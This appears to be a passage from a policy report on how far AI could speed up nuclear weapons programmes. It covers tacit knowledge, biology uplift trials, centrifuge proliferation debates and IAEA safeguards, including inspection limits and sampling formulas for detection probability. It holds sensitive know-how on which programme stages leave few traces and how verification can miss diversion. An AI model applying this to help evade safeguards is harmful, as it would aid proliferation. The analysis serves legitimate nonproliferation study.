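The longer article reports a judgement that Iraq's greatest weakness was its "lack of skilled personnel". The programme also suffered when Israel bombed its reactor in 1981, which pushed it towards uranium enrichment, generally the harder route in the sociologists' view. Iraq had already done well at the search that an AI system can now do in hours, but this did not get it a bomb. A model, however, could also have answered the Iraqis' questions when something went wrong.

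Libya got even less for its money from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. The political scientist Alexander Montgomery writes in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that it bought incomplete plans and used or broken parts for a poor centrifuge. The plans did not explain why the designers had chosen one material or dimension over another, so the buyers could not tell which features they could safely change. Khan said that the Libyans and Iranians lacked the infrastructure, trained people and know-how to use what they got. He had an interest in making his sales look harmless, but the outcome in Libya supports his claim.

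However, Libya is a weak test of what a determined state could do. Montgomery notes that its leaders may have wanted the programme mainly as a bargaining chip. An AI system might have saved them some money by warning them that the plans were incomplete and the parts were bad, but they would still have needed a workforce that could make better parts.

Good documents can also set a programme back. Montgomery cites an estimate by the physicist Scott Kemp that Pakistan took six years to complete its centrifuge, which began from stolen plans for a demanding machine, while countries that developed simpler machines themselves took an average of two. Having the plans led Pakistan to attempt a design beyond its industry's abilities. A model that recommends the most advanced published option could lead a state into the same mistake, although a model with access to this history might advise against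 it.

### Whether the skill can be lost

Tacit knowledge exists only in people, so it disappears if they retire without training successors. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if everyone stopped designing nuclear weapons for long enough, perhaps two generations, the weapons would in a sense have been "uninvented". A state could build them again, but that would be more like reinventing them than copying them. Ritchie (2023) takes up the idea in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* and treats the erosion of such knowledge as one part of making disarmament hard to reverse.

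The United States has lost some of this knowledge. In the 2000s it needed more Fogbank, a classified warhead material it had last made in the 1980s, to refurbish the W76, a warhead for submarine missiles. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2009 that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) had kept few records of how Fogbank was made and that almost everyone who knew the process had retired or left. The resulting problems cost about $69 million and delayed the first refurbished warhead by a year. The NNSA eventually made the material again.

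Los Alamos later explained that the old process for making Fogbank had depended on an impurity in one of the ingredients. Modern ingredients were cleaner, so the new batches came out wrong. Accounts of Fogbank usually emphasise the retirement of the original workers, but those workers had not known that the impurity mattered and could not have told their successors about it. Even perfect records of what they believed they were doing might have left it out. An AI system might have found the cause sooner by comparing measurements of old and new samples, but it could not have found it by reading.

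The effort to restore production of plutonium pits, the cores of American warheads, has gone on much longer. Large-scale production stopped in 1989, when the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado closed. Los Alamos finished the new programme's first pit certified for the stockpile in October 2024. By law the NNSA must be able to make at least 80 a year in 2030, but it has said it will miss that date. In January 2023 the GAO found that the agency had no full schedule or cost estimate, and identified at least $18 billion to $24 billion in costs from the agency's documents. Most of this money is for buildings and equipment that meet modern safety rules, and Los Alamos had made small numbers of pits since Rocky Flats closed. The case is therefore better evidence that rebuilding an industry is hard, even for a country that has all its own drawings, than that skill was lost.

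MacKenzie and Spinardi gave three reasons not to push their claim too far. People in a later programme would know that the task can be done and roughly how hard it is. Some of the skill exists in civilian nuclear power and in other military work, so it would survive. Some cruder weapons may also need less of it. In the newspaper article, they accepted that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly once they had the material.

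### Why programmes became slower

The political scientist Jacques Hymans finds in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* that later nuclear weapons programmes were slower and failed more often, even though nuclear knowledge became more available every decade. He counts 17 states that made a dedicated effort to build a bomb. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began in 1970 or later, three succeeded, in about 17 years on average; six gave up or were stopped; and Iran's outcome was open when he wrote. Libya's effort lasted 33 years.

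Hymans attributes the difference to management. Scientists and technicians do careful, difficult work for years when their leaders respect their professional standards, but do it badly when leaders meddle, set them against each other or demand quick results. Leaders in states with weak institutions can do this unchecked, and so wreck their own programmes without meaning to. Lack of experience does not explain the difference, because most of the later states had run at least a research reactor for years before they decided to seek a weapon, while the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain started when the field barely existed.

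A Carnegie Endowment review of the book (2013) describes its contrasting examples of Yugoslavia and China. Tito ordered his generals to produce a bomb after India's 1974 test, but poor organisation and the loss of scientists to the West had already damaged Yugoslavia's nuclear programme, and nothing came of the order. In China, Mao gave the project high priority and left it to Nie Rongzhen, a gifted organiser who was free to get the best from his staff.

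The later average is based on only three countries: South Africa took five years, less than Britain or France, North Korea took 29, and Pakistan fell in between. Hymans dates North Korea's success to 2009 because he regards its first test, in 2006, as a failure. He warns that every list of past programmes is unreliable. Much else changed after 1970. The NPT came into force, suppliers tightened export controls, Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria, and most of the strongest scientific powers already had the bomb. Hymans considers the treaty, alliances, military threats and money, and finds them useful but insufficient explanations. His figures cannot separate the effect of bad management from the effects of these other factors, several of which probably contributed.

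They are still hard to reconcile with the idea that a lack of public knowledge held states back. If management was a large part of the trouble, an AI system would not help a badly run programme much. Engineers who are afraid to report a failed trial will also leave it out of the records, so the model will base its advice on false records. AI could help such a leader in one way, by reducing the number of skilled people whose goodwill the programme depends on.

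### Skill that could be written down

The opposing argument is that much of the knowledge people call tacit could be put into words but has not been written down. For example, a technician who knows that a certain noise means a worn bearing can explain this to a colleague in one sentence. Nobody has written it down because there was always a colleague there to tell in person.

Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments for biology rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier, which creates a false sense of security. One of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses and built an explosive. From such cases they list what makes a technical project succeed, and argue that a language model can put each element into words. They then questioned three models from 2024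 about recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA, and judged the guidance accurate.

This is good evidence that models can state things that specialists had assumed people could learn only through practice. It is weaker evidence that people can act on those statements, because Brent and McKelvey assessed the models' answers but not the work of anyone following them in a laboratory. The Norwegian successfully made one batch of a chemical product, but a plant that produces fissile material has to keep many machines running together for months.

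AI can also help with faults that nobody has described in advance. Current models can read photographs, instrument traces and logs, so an engineer can show them a problem without knowing the technical terms for it. The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, consists of questions about faults in laboratory work, many of them with images. OpenAI's o3 model scored higher than 94 per cent of the expert virologists who took it. Beginners used to take such questions to their most experienced colleague. A state's programme could also give the model years of its own sensor data, which would include patterns that no technician had noticed.

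How well AI models could diagnose faults in a nuclear plant is uncertain. Models learned to diagnose laboratory faults partly from a large public literature and from forums where biologists describe failed experiments. Few such records from enrichment plants are public, so a new programme would first have to build up a record of its own failures. A model might then reduce the number of trials needed, perhaps by a lot, but each trial would still take as long as the equipment requires.

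States also employ people who already have much of the skill. A country with an aircraft industry, a chemical industry and a power reactor has machinists, metallurgists and control engineers who have spent their careers making difficult processes work. They lack some specific experience, but they are well placed to use a model's suggestions and notice when these are wrong. A lack of tacit knowledge is therefore a much smaller obstacle for several hundred engineers, who can acquire the missing skill if they have time and something to practise on, than the serious one it is for a few amateurs with a chatbot.

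### Absorbing a new technology

Montgomery doubts that states will find this easy. He divides the spread of a technology into stages, in which a user gets access to it, puts it into use, and then changes existing systems to fit it. Meanwhile, other states try to contain the effects. Programmes often fail after the first stage because they lack what he calls absorption capacity: money, room to experiment, and an organisation mature enough to learn. The programmes that most want outside help are often the least able to use it. Montgomery expects AI, 3D printing and satellite sensing together to have a small net effect on proliferation.

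Allison and Herzog reply that his examples are mostly hardware, while AI is a general-purpose commercial product that people in almost every country already use. A state would therefore have skilled users from the start, much as Ukraine had drone-racing hobbyists who became the core of its military drone force. They expect models to automate the transfer of tacit knowledge and, in the worst case, to rival whole weapon design teams within a few years.

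AI is easier to adopt than a centrifuge. It needs no spare parts from abroad, gives explanations in the user's language, and can adjust its advice to the machines a country has. It can also answer questions, which the Libyans could not get from their drawings. But the comparison with Ukraine leaves out a difference in skills. The hobbyists there could already fly drones, which was the skill the army needed, whereas people who are good at using language models do not necessarily know how to run the reprocessing plant that a state has to absorb.

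Specialists consulted for *Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025) mostly sided with the sceptics. The year-long study, funded by a US defence agency, combined a survey, interviews and a workshop. It concluded that AI offers efficiency in the nuclear field but does not enable people to build weapons if they could not otherwise do so. Many interviewees observed that people who need AI to answer basic technical questions probably could not put the answers into practice. AI could also create a need for new tacit knowledge, as teams learn how to work with it.

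This is informed opinion, and the study chose its experts partly because they advise or support governments. Bajema and Zarka also say their view would change if robots could do hands-on work, or if models mastered the underlying sciences and began to advance them on their own. AI had started to settle open questions in physics by late 2026, so the second condition has been partly met. Robots' ability to do hands-on work has probably changed less.

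### Trials in biology laboratories

Controlled trials of AI assistance exist in biology but not in the nuclear field, and their results differ greatly between written planning and laboratory work. In a trial that Anthropic published in May 2025, participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon but did no laboratory work. Those with the company's Claude Opus 4 model scored 2.53 times as high as those without it, according to *how to solve ai biosecurity*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum.

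The research group Active Site tested laboratory work that summer and published the results in February 2026. It randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. They attempted five tasks that together resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence of work, compared with five of the 76 without.

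People with models did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69 per cent of them succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of those without models, but even that gap could be due to chance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The novices with models also tended to get further before they failed.

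The trial does not prove that tacit knowledge still protects against misuse, though some people have taken it as proof. Only nine people finished in all, so the main result is compatible with models nearly tripling the success rate or cutting it by three quarters. The trial also used models from mid-2025, which were well behind the current ones. It does rule out the idea that a chatbot of that time could turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers in a few weeks.

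A state's programme differs from the trial in ways that could make AI advice more or less useful. Its engineers already know how to work with equipment, so they could act on advice that a novice would waste, but they also have less to gain from it. They would have years instead of weeks. A programme can also choose its people. If one beginner in twenty turns out to be good with their hands, a government can hire that one and train the next group under them, which no individual in the trial could do.

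However, an engineer who damages a row of centrifuges may wait months for replacements, which the country may not be able to make at all, while a biologist can replace a ruined culture the next morning. To capture that difference, a trial on civilian nuclear work would have to go beyond desk tasks and measure how long experienced engineers took to get an unfamiliar plant running reliably. Such a trial would be expensive and slow for much the same reasons that the real weapons programmes were.

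## Why fissile material production takes time and is hard to hide

The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, spent most of its money on making fissile material. By the end of 1945 it had cost about $1.9 billion, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. Of that, 63 per cent went to the enrichment complex at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, 21 per cent to the plutonium complex at Hanford, Washington, and 4 per cent to the design laboratory at Los Alamos. In *The price of the Manhattan Project*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) uses these figures to suggest that the bomb was more an industrial project than a scientific one. Oppenheimer similarly told Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb". Wellerstein argues that Germany failed because it never got from laboratory work to industrial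 production, although its physicists were not very far behind.

A step's share of a programme's cost does not show how much of the time it took, and the wartime US programme is an extreme case. It pursued three enrichment technologies in parallel (National Park Service, *What is the Manhattan Project?*), whereas a later programme could pick one. Still, Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, called the production of fissile material the most difficult step in building a nuclear weapon. Scott Kemp has since become a leading critic of the idea that technology holds states back, and he disputes how hard the step still is.

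The published record makes physics seem more important than it is, because physics was the easiest part to release. Wellerstein notes that official accounts dwelt on physics that scientists around the world largely knew already, and left out the chemistry, the metallurgy and the construction of the plants. Civilian nuclear companies have published a lot since then, but an AI system that combines open documents probably still finds the most material on the subjects that delay a programme least.

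### From ore to weapon material

Both routes to fissile material start with a uranium mine and a mill that concentrates the ore. On the enrichment route, a chemical plant turns the uranium into a gas for the centrifuges. One centrifuge raises the share of uranium-235 only slightly, so engineers connect many of them in a cascade, and the gas passes from one to the next. Another plant turns the enriched gas into metal. On the plutonium route, a factory makes the uranium into reactor fuel. The used fuel contains the plutonium and is intensely radioactive, so operators let it cool and then reprocess it by remote control behind thick shielding.

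Each of these plants takes time to build and more time to commission, which means starting the equipment, then finding and correcting faults until it runs reliably. In 1960 Union Carbide, a contractor to the US Atomic Energy Commission, studied how long various countries would need to enrich uranium for weapons with centrifuges. It expected that getting many connected machines to work together would take up an important part of that time. It had seen no sign that anyone had yet run even two centrifuges connected together. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) reproduces the declassified study.

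A working plant then has to run until it has made enough fissile material for a weapon. The Congressional Research Service explains that the time enrichment takes depends on the plant's capacity, the amount of uranium that goes in, and how enriched that uranium already is. The estimate for Iran fell from a year to a week because Iran had installed more centrifuges and built up a stock of partly enriched uranium. US officials thought that even a return to the limits of the 2015 agreement would not have restored the full year, because Iran had learned from operating more advanced centrifuges.

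### What outsiders can notice

A US National Research Council committee judged in *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) that building and running the production plants are generally the easiest parts of a weapons programme to detect.

Construction is visible in satellite images. Uranium mines and mills are easy to identify in them, and the production plants of the existing nuclear powers have distinctive shapes. A state that cannot make some of the equipment or materials has to buy them abroad, and the sellers, shippers and banks all keep records. Plants also draw electricity, give off heat and release small amounts of gas, liquid and dust, some of which no other industry produces.

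The people who work on a secret programme can also expose it. South Africa's secret weapons programme reportedly employed about 1,000 people in all, never more than 300 at a time. Thousands more probably worked in uranium mining, chemical conversion and enrichment, which were not secret. The committee thought that even a state with experience of nuclear weapons would need at least several hundred people for an entirely secret programme, and that a leak by one of them could expose it. AI might reduce the number of analysts and designers, so fewer people would know what the work was for. The programme would still need builders, machinists and plant operators, who make up most of the workforce.

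Faster desk research does little to reduce the other traces, because desk research did not cause them. Purchasing is an exception, because a state that can design a substitute for an imported part has one fewer suspicious order to place.

Detection is harder when a secret programme sits inside a large civil nuclear industry. It is harder still when a state gets its material from a hidden stock or from another country, because it then needs no production plant.

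### Why reactors are easier to find than centrifuges

A reactor that makes plutonium for weapons is a large structure with special features, and it releases a great deal of heat into the air, a river or the sea, where infrared sensors on satellites can detect it. Reprocessing the fuel then releases radioactive gases that are hard to contain because they barely react with other substances. The committee concluded that a state would find it practically impossible to hide plutonium production. Kemp agreed in an interview for MIT News' *Explained* that plutonium production is easier to detect than enrichment, but he was more cautious and thought that a search for the escaping gases might or might not succeed.

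These signs also come late, since a reactor gives off heat and gases only once it is running. Before that, outsiders have to rely on evidence of construction, purchases and the people involved.

Enrichment used to be just as conspicuous. The early nuclear powers mostly used gaseous diffusion, which pushes uranium gas through porous barriers, in enormous plants that used huge amounts of electricity. A small centrifuge plant can resemble an ordinary large commercial building in size and power use. It releases very little uranium in normal operation, and most of that soon turns into compounds that also occur in nature. Only particles with an altered share of uranium-235 clearly point to enrichment, and investigators can collect those reliably only if they already know where to look. The switch to centrifuges has probably done more to hide enrichment than AI has so far.

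*Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs* (Kemp, 2016) reports that, as of 2016, nobody had deployed a robust system for finding secret programmes by their releases to the environment. The review attributes this to high costs, the limits of the detectors and uncertainty about how strong the signals would be. It concludes that, in the long run, governments will have to verify nuclear agreements by other means.

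The Congressional Research Service reports that US officials once judged that Iran was more likely to make weapon material at a secret centrifuge plant than at a declared one. However, neither US officials nor the IAEA have publicly described evidence that Iran was doing so. The well-known estimate that Iran would need one year to make enough material for a weapon assumed that it would use its declared plants, so the estimate did not cover production at a secret one.

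### Kemp's argument

If a small plant is so hard to see, a state's main difficulty is building one. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that building one is no longer very difficult. The basic gas centrifuge dates from the 1960s, and he believes nearly all states could now make it without foreign help and without buying export-controlled goods. He concludes that policies that deny technology will not be enough and that governments should address the reasons states want nuclear weapons.

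He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that he had studied the history of 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. He also used once-secret American and British government studies. He found that fourteen countries had acquired centrifuges with only minimal technical and human resources, which many or most developing countries could arguably match today (Nextgov's *Expert* (2014)). Technology was a real barrier at first, but it faded in the 1970s and 1980s because ordinary engineering and manufacturing improved while the centrifuge stayed the same.

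The declassified American papers support him in part. Union Carbide wrote in 1960 that it "would not be too difficult" to build a small secret centrifuge plant, and an Atomic Energy Commission official thought that 20 to 30 countries had the necessary skills. The company then tested the idea with a team that, by Kemp's account, had no more than 15 people and took 15 months to master the centrifuge, make all its parts and run a small cascade.

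That team worked from a Soviet design that the Austrian scientist Gernot Zippe, a former prisoner of war in the Soviet Union, had already reproduced for the Americans. It could also draw on American industry. The cascade was an experiment, not even a pilot plant. Union Carbide estimated in 1960 that a highly industrial state such as Sweden, starting from nothing, would need about five years to produce weapon material. It estimated that a state with limited industry would need six and a half years, and one with almost none would need eight years and foreign help. In 1964 it raised the figure for an unaided industrial state to eight years.

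Kemp thinks one difficulty remains, which is knowing how to run a research and development programme. He names Libya, and possibly Iraq, as countries held back by their own institutions, which fits Hymans's explanation of why programmes became slower. Kemp also does not want to abolish export controls. They still hinder states that want higher-performance centrifuges or another route to fissile material, and they make things harder for badly run programmes.

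### The replies to Kemp

The states that have caused most concern did not build their centrifuges the way Kemp describes. The presentation *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation* notes that Pakistan, Iran and North Korea could not make the machines themselves and relied on illicit and questionable purchases abroad. Kemp's successful cases include Italy and Sweden, which never built nuclear weapons. A country that is good at building centrifuges is often rich, stable and well connected, and has less reason to want a bomb.

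Montgomery goes further and calls the spread of centrifuges a net success for nonproliferation. The Khan network sold its customers a difficult design that the Europeans who developed it had already abandoned. Iran recognised that the design was poor but could not test its first new type of centrifuge until 2009. Because the network's customers all used the same parts, intelligence services learned what to watch for, and discovering the supplier exposed the buyers as well. North Korea did better because it chose a superior design and quickly moved to making the parts at home, probably by 2009. However, it had already tested a plutonium weapon in 2006, so the centrifuges did not speed up its first bomb.

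Much of this is compatible with Kemp, whose own figures show that borrowed plans slowed Pakistan down. Montgomery's cases involve states that imported a demanding centrifuge, while Kemp's claim is about a state that develops a simple one. It is unclear whether a government in a hurry to build a weapon and hide its programme would have the patience to develop the simple machine. Pakistan had planned to build one but dropped it in favour of Khan's plans. Peter Jenkins, reviewing Kemp's article, notes that the American nuclear community has argued since 1945 over whether to restrict technology or influence motives, and doubts that one article will settle the argument.

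Kemp says that making either material is "a major operation that requires people and time", which gives traditional intelligence some chance of finding a plant that is hard to see from space. But knowing that a plant exists can still leave large gaps. In 2026 the IAEA knew of an enrichment site at Esfahan in Iran but not its exact location or status, according to the Arms Control Association. The agency had no access at the time.

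The dispute affects how much difference AI could make. If Kemp is right, most states have been able to build centrifuges for decades, so AI may help them do it faster but adds little to their ability to do it at all. If his critics are right, the states most likely to try lack industry and organisation, which an AI system can only partly supply.

### An invented timetable

As a hypothetical example, suppose a nuclear weapons programme takes ten years, with three spent on knowledge work (reading, calculating, comparing options and designing) and seven on building the plant, getting it to run and making the material. If AI makes the knowledge work three times as fast, that work takes one year and the programme takes eight. If AI makes the knowledge work instantaneous, the programme takes seven.

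If knowledge work takes up a share *k* of a programme's time and AI makes that work *s* times as fast, the programme takes (1 − *k*) + *k*/*s* of its original time. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If *k* is 0.3, the programme still takes at least 70% of its original time, however fast AI makes the knowledge work.

The calculation assumes that all the knowledge work is finished before the plant work starts. If the programme does its three years of knowledge work alongside the seven years of plant work, it takes seven years with or without AI. Most programmes would fall somewhere between these two cases, because somebody has to choose a type of plant before construction can start. If one year of knowledge work has to come first and the other two can overlap with construction, the programme takes eight years, and AI that did the knowledge work instantly would save one.

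Union Carbide's 1964 study estimated that an industrial state would need eight years to produce fissile material, or five if it had some technical knowledge of American developments. For a state with limited industry, the same knowledge cut the time from about nine years to about seven. States with almost no industry could not do it alone, and would need around nine years even with the knowledge, foreign advisers and imported equipment. Information therefore saved the most time for the states with the most industry, but they still needed five years. These were a contractor's guesses about a young technology, and they assumed secret information from people who had run the machines. An AI system that reads open documents would presumably provide less direct knowledge.

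Allison and Herzog, who are more worried about AI than most, include a similar limit in their model because a state "even with superintelligent design aids" is constrained by the supply of material and the rate at which plants can process it. The limit is a ceiling on the state's abilities, and they admit that its height is a stylised choice. Raising the ceiling by a sixth increased the expected number of undetected weapons programmes by roughly 15 per cent when AI improved fastest, and hardly changed it when AI improved slowly.

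### Speeding up the plant itself

The limit of seven years holds only if AI does not shorten the other seven years. For example, those years might consist of three years of construction, three of commissioning and one of making the material, and AI might also halve the commissioning time.

| Invented case | Knowledge work | Construction | Commissioning | Making the material | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
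| Without AI | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| Knowledge work three times as fast | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Knowledge work instantaneous | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| Knowledge work three times as fast, commissioning twice as fast | 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 6.5 |

An AI system that is good at helping with work in the plant therefore saves more time than one that is perfect at gathering open information. The difference is larger when knowledge work overlaps with construction, because faster reading then saves no time, while faster commissioning still cuts the total from seven years to five and a half.

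Commissioning is a plausible place for AI to help, because much of it is working out why something failed. A system that reads the records of every machine in a plant could detect that the failures share a cause and suggest which test to run next. Allison and Herzog expect language models to guide decisions about enrichment, reactors and reprocessing as well as weapon design. They worry about the combination with 3D printing, which could let a state make parts that it would otherwise have to import. There is little public evidence for any of this in a secret plant, and the physical work limits how much time AI could save. Some faults appear only after months of running, and someone then has to make the new part. A twofold speed-up may be too high an estimate, or too low for a badly confused programme.

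Good advice at the start could also shorten everything that follows. Choosing the machine is knowledge work and might take a few weeks. By Kemp's figures, Pakistan's mistake in that choice delayed it by about four years, and a similar mistake would delay the invented programme by more time than instantaneous reading could save. Advice on this choice may be the most valuable thing that information aggregation offers a state, although a government that wants the most advanced machine for prestige may ignore it.

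Once a state has made most of its material, the time it needs to build a bomb depends mainly on weaponization. Iran was in that position before the attacks of 2025, when US intelligence calculated that its stock, if enriched further, would have been enough for more than a dozen weapons. The IAEA believes that the stock is still in the country, including about 440 kilograms enriched to near weapons grade. Most of that is probably buried in tunnels at Esfahan, according to the Arms Control Association, and Iran's foreign minister said in March 2026 that there was no plan to recover it. Iran is therefore held up by access to material again, and a language model can do little to help dig it out.

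The warning other governments get depends partly on which stage of the programme AI shortens. Reading and calculating leave few traces, so a state that cuts its knowledge work from three years to one removes two years in which outsiders would have had little to detect. In the invented programme, seven years still pass between the start of construction and the finished material, so inspectors have as long as before to find the plant. Faster commissioning would shorten that period to five and a half years, giving inspectors a year and a half less to find it.

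## How the IAEA checks declared nuclear material

A state with a civil nuclear industry could get fissile material by taking it from plants it already runs lawfully, which would save the years needed to build a secret plant. The IAEA calls this diversion. Its routine inspections aim to detect diversion early, and to deter states by making early detection likely. Inspectors start from the state's own reports, and much of their work is bookkeeping, counting and weighing.

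### What a state declares

In most countries, inspectors get their authority from the comprehensive safeguards agreement that the NPT requires. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, this agreement covers even material the state has failed to declare. Looking for such material outside the declared plants takes other methods and the wider access that many states have granted under the Additional Protocol. At the declared plants, the agency checks that no material has gone missing and that nobody is making or processing material without reporting it.

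The state's first report, which lists all its nuclear material, is due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. Uranium mines and ore fall outside the full accounting rules, which apply once the uranium is pure enough to enrich or to make into fuel. From then on, the state reports every change in its inventory within 30 days of the end of the month in which it happened. When an operator takes inventory at a plant, the state sends the agency a list of every batch there.

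The state must also describe each plant, including its layout, how material flows through it and how the operator tracks that material. An older rule let states wait to provide this information until about 180 days before material was due to arrive. The current rule requires states to provide the first information as soon as they decide to build a plant. Iran stopped applying the current rule in 2021 and is the only state with significant nuclear activities under an NPT safeguards agreement that does not follow it, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

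Inspectors compare the finished building with the design description, and they may return to check it until the plant is dismantled or made unusable. The agency uses the description to decide where to measure and put cameras, so an unreported change to the building could undermine the rest of its work there. If the agency receives the description early, designers can also leave room for its equipment. Madden (2026), an IAEA safeguards evaluator, argues in the article *Viewpoint* that this avoids costly alterations later, especially for new types of reactor.

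### Records and inspections

Operators keep accounting records of how much material is where, and operating records of how the plant has run. Inspectors compare these records with each other and with the state's reports. At a reactor, for example, the operating records show how much heat the fuel has produced, so inspectors can work out how much plutonium the fuel should contain. To go unnoticed, a false entry therefore has to match the other records, the state's reports and the inspectors' own measurements.

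The agency gives at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection at plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and a week's notice elsewhere. It may carry out some inspections without notice. During routine inspections, inspectors may visit only agreed points in the plant. The safeguards agreement also limits the amount of inspection. A plant with very little material gets at most one routine inspection a year, and a reactor gets at most 50 person-days of inspection a year. At large plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, the limit rises with the square root of the amount of material, so a plant with four times as much material may receive only twice as much inspection. The agency often needs less inspection than these limits allow.

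The IAEA's Safeguards Statement for 2024 reports more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations in 190 states. The average is a little over two per location, but the number differs greatly between a university laboratory and a reprocessing plant. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 activities in 191 states and collected nearly 1,000 samples, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

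### How much and how soon

The agency cannot look for every missing gram, so it plans around the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material from which it cannot rule out that a state could make a weapon. The figure allows for losses during manufacture, so it is not the minimum amount that a weapon contains. The agency also estimates how long a state would need to convert each material into finished metal parts for a weapon. The IAEA gives these values:

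| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg of plutonium | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks in other forms |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks in other forms |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes of uranium | 3–12 months |

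The agency uses conversion times to set timeliness goals, which specify how soon it should detect the loss of one significant quantity. The goal is one month for highly enriched uranium and longer for material that would take longer to convert, so inspectors can visit a store of natural uranium much less often than a store of separated plutonium.

The one-month detection goal is longer than the agency's own estimate of the time needed to convert highly enriched uranium into metal weapon parts. Inspectors who meet the goal might therefore discover the loss only after the state had made the parts. The state would still have to assemble the weapon, and the estimate assumes that everything else was ready beforehand. Other governments would therefore probably have longer than the estimate suggests, but the goal does not guarantee them time to respond.

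### Choosing what to measure

Once inspectors know what a store should contain, they check that the material is there. They can count and weigh containers, and use radiation detectors to measure what is inside without opening them. For greater precision, they take small samples for analysis at the agency's laboratory in Seibersdorf, Austria. Used fuel gives off a faint blue glow under water, and inspectors can view the glow from above to tell real fuel from other objects of the same shape.

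Measuring every item would take too long, so inspectors choose some at random. The number they choose depends on the detection probability, which is the chance that they would notice a diversion if one had happened. At a detection probability of 90 per cent, inspectors would miss the diversion of a significant quantity one time in ten. This does not mean that the agency is 90 per cent sure that the state is honest.

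Suppose a store holds *N* items and a state has falsified *d* of them. If inspectors choose *n* items at random, each falsified item escapes with a probability of about 1 − *n*/*N*, and all of them escape with a probability of about (1 − *n*/*N*)^*d*. The agency decides what chance of missing the diversion it will accept, called β, and sets the two equal. Solving for *n* gives the sampling rule:

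*n* = *N*(1 − β^(1/*d*))

For example, a store might hold 100 containers with 0.8 kilograms of plutonium in each. A state would have to empty ten of them to get 8 kilograms, so *d* is 10. If the agency accepts a 10 per cent chance of missing this, β is 0.1, and 0.1^(1/10) is about 0.794. The formula gives 100 × 0.206, or 20.6, so inspectors measure 21 containers. The formula is an approximation. An exact calculation for 21 containers gives a detection probability of about 92 per cent, slightly above the 90 per cent required.

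The agency commonly uses detection probabilities of 20, 50 and 90 per cent, which it calls low, medium and high. In the same store, inspectors would have to measure 3 containers to reach the low level and 7 to reach the medium level. The amount in each container matters even more. If each held 8 kilograms, a state would need to empty only one, and inspectors would have to measure 90 of the 100 to reach the high level. In a store of 1,000 containers with 0.8 kilograms in each, they would have to measure 206 to reach that level, because the state would still have to empty only ten.

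The rule assumes that inspectors recognise a falsified item whenever they measure one. A quick test may detect an empty container but not one missing a small amount of material, so inspectors often divide the sample between quick tests and a smaller number of precise measurements. The real detection probability can be lower than the chosen level if the measurements are not good enough to identify falsified items.

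### Seals and cameras

Inspectors use seals and cameras to maintain continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record showing where verified material is and that nobody has tampered with it. Without this record, they would have to start again at every visit. After measuring a container, an inspector can seal it so that nobody can open it without breaking the seal or damaging the container. If both are intact at the next visit, the inspector does not need to measure the container again.

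Some seals are simple devices with unique markings, which inspectors remove and replace. Others have a battery and an electronic circuit that records every opening, and can report to the IAEA remotely. Xinhua reported that in 2025 the agency verified more than 24,000 seals and maintained nearly 1,400 cameras. Staff review the camera recordings with the help of software. Where material is hard to measure again, the agency normally uses two independent monitoring methods, so that it still has a record if one fails.

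A broken seal does not prove diversion, because an operator may have broken it by accident or in an emergency. Inspectors measure the material again to find out. This requires access, which the agency has lacked at the bombed sites in Iran, where it lost continuity of knowledge in 2025. *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (Kelly, 2026) reported that inspectors' first goal on returning would be to check whether the seals were intact and whether any material was missing.

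### The material balance

Counting and seals work well at most reactors, where the fuel comes in separate assemblies that stay whole. They are not enough where a plant handles material as a gas, liquid or powder, as enrichment, fuel fabrication and reprocessing plants do. There, the operator draws up a material balance for each part of the plant, usually once a year:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

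If a plant starts the year with 200 kilograms, receives 150, ships 140 and has 209.6 at the end, 0.4 kilograms is unaccounted for. Even a small difference at a reactor would be a sign of a mistake or diversion, but at a plant that handles loose material it is normal, because none of the four figures is exact. Scales and chemical analyses have errors, and some material sticks to pipes and filters, where the operator can only estimate the amount. The difference can also be negative, as if the plant had gained material.

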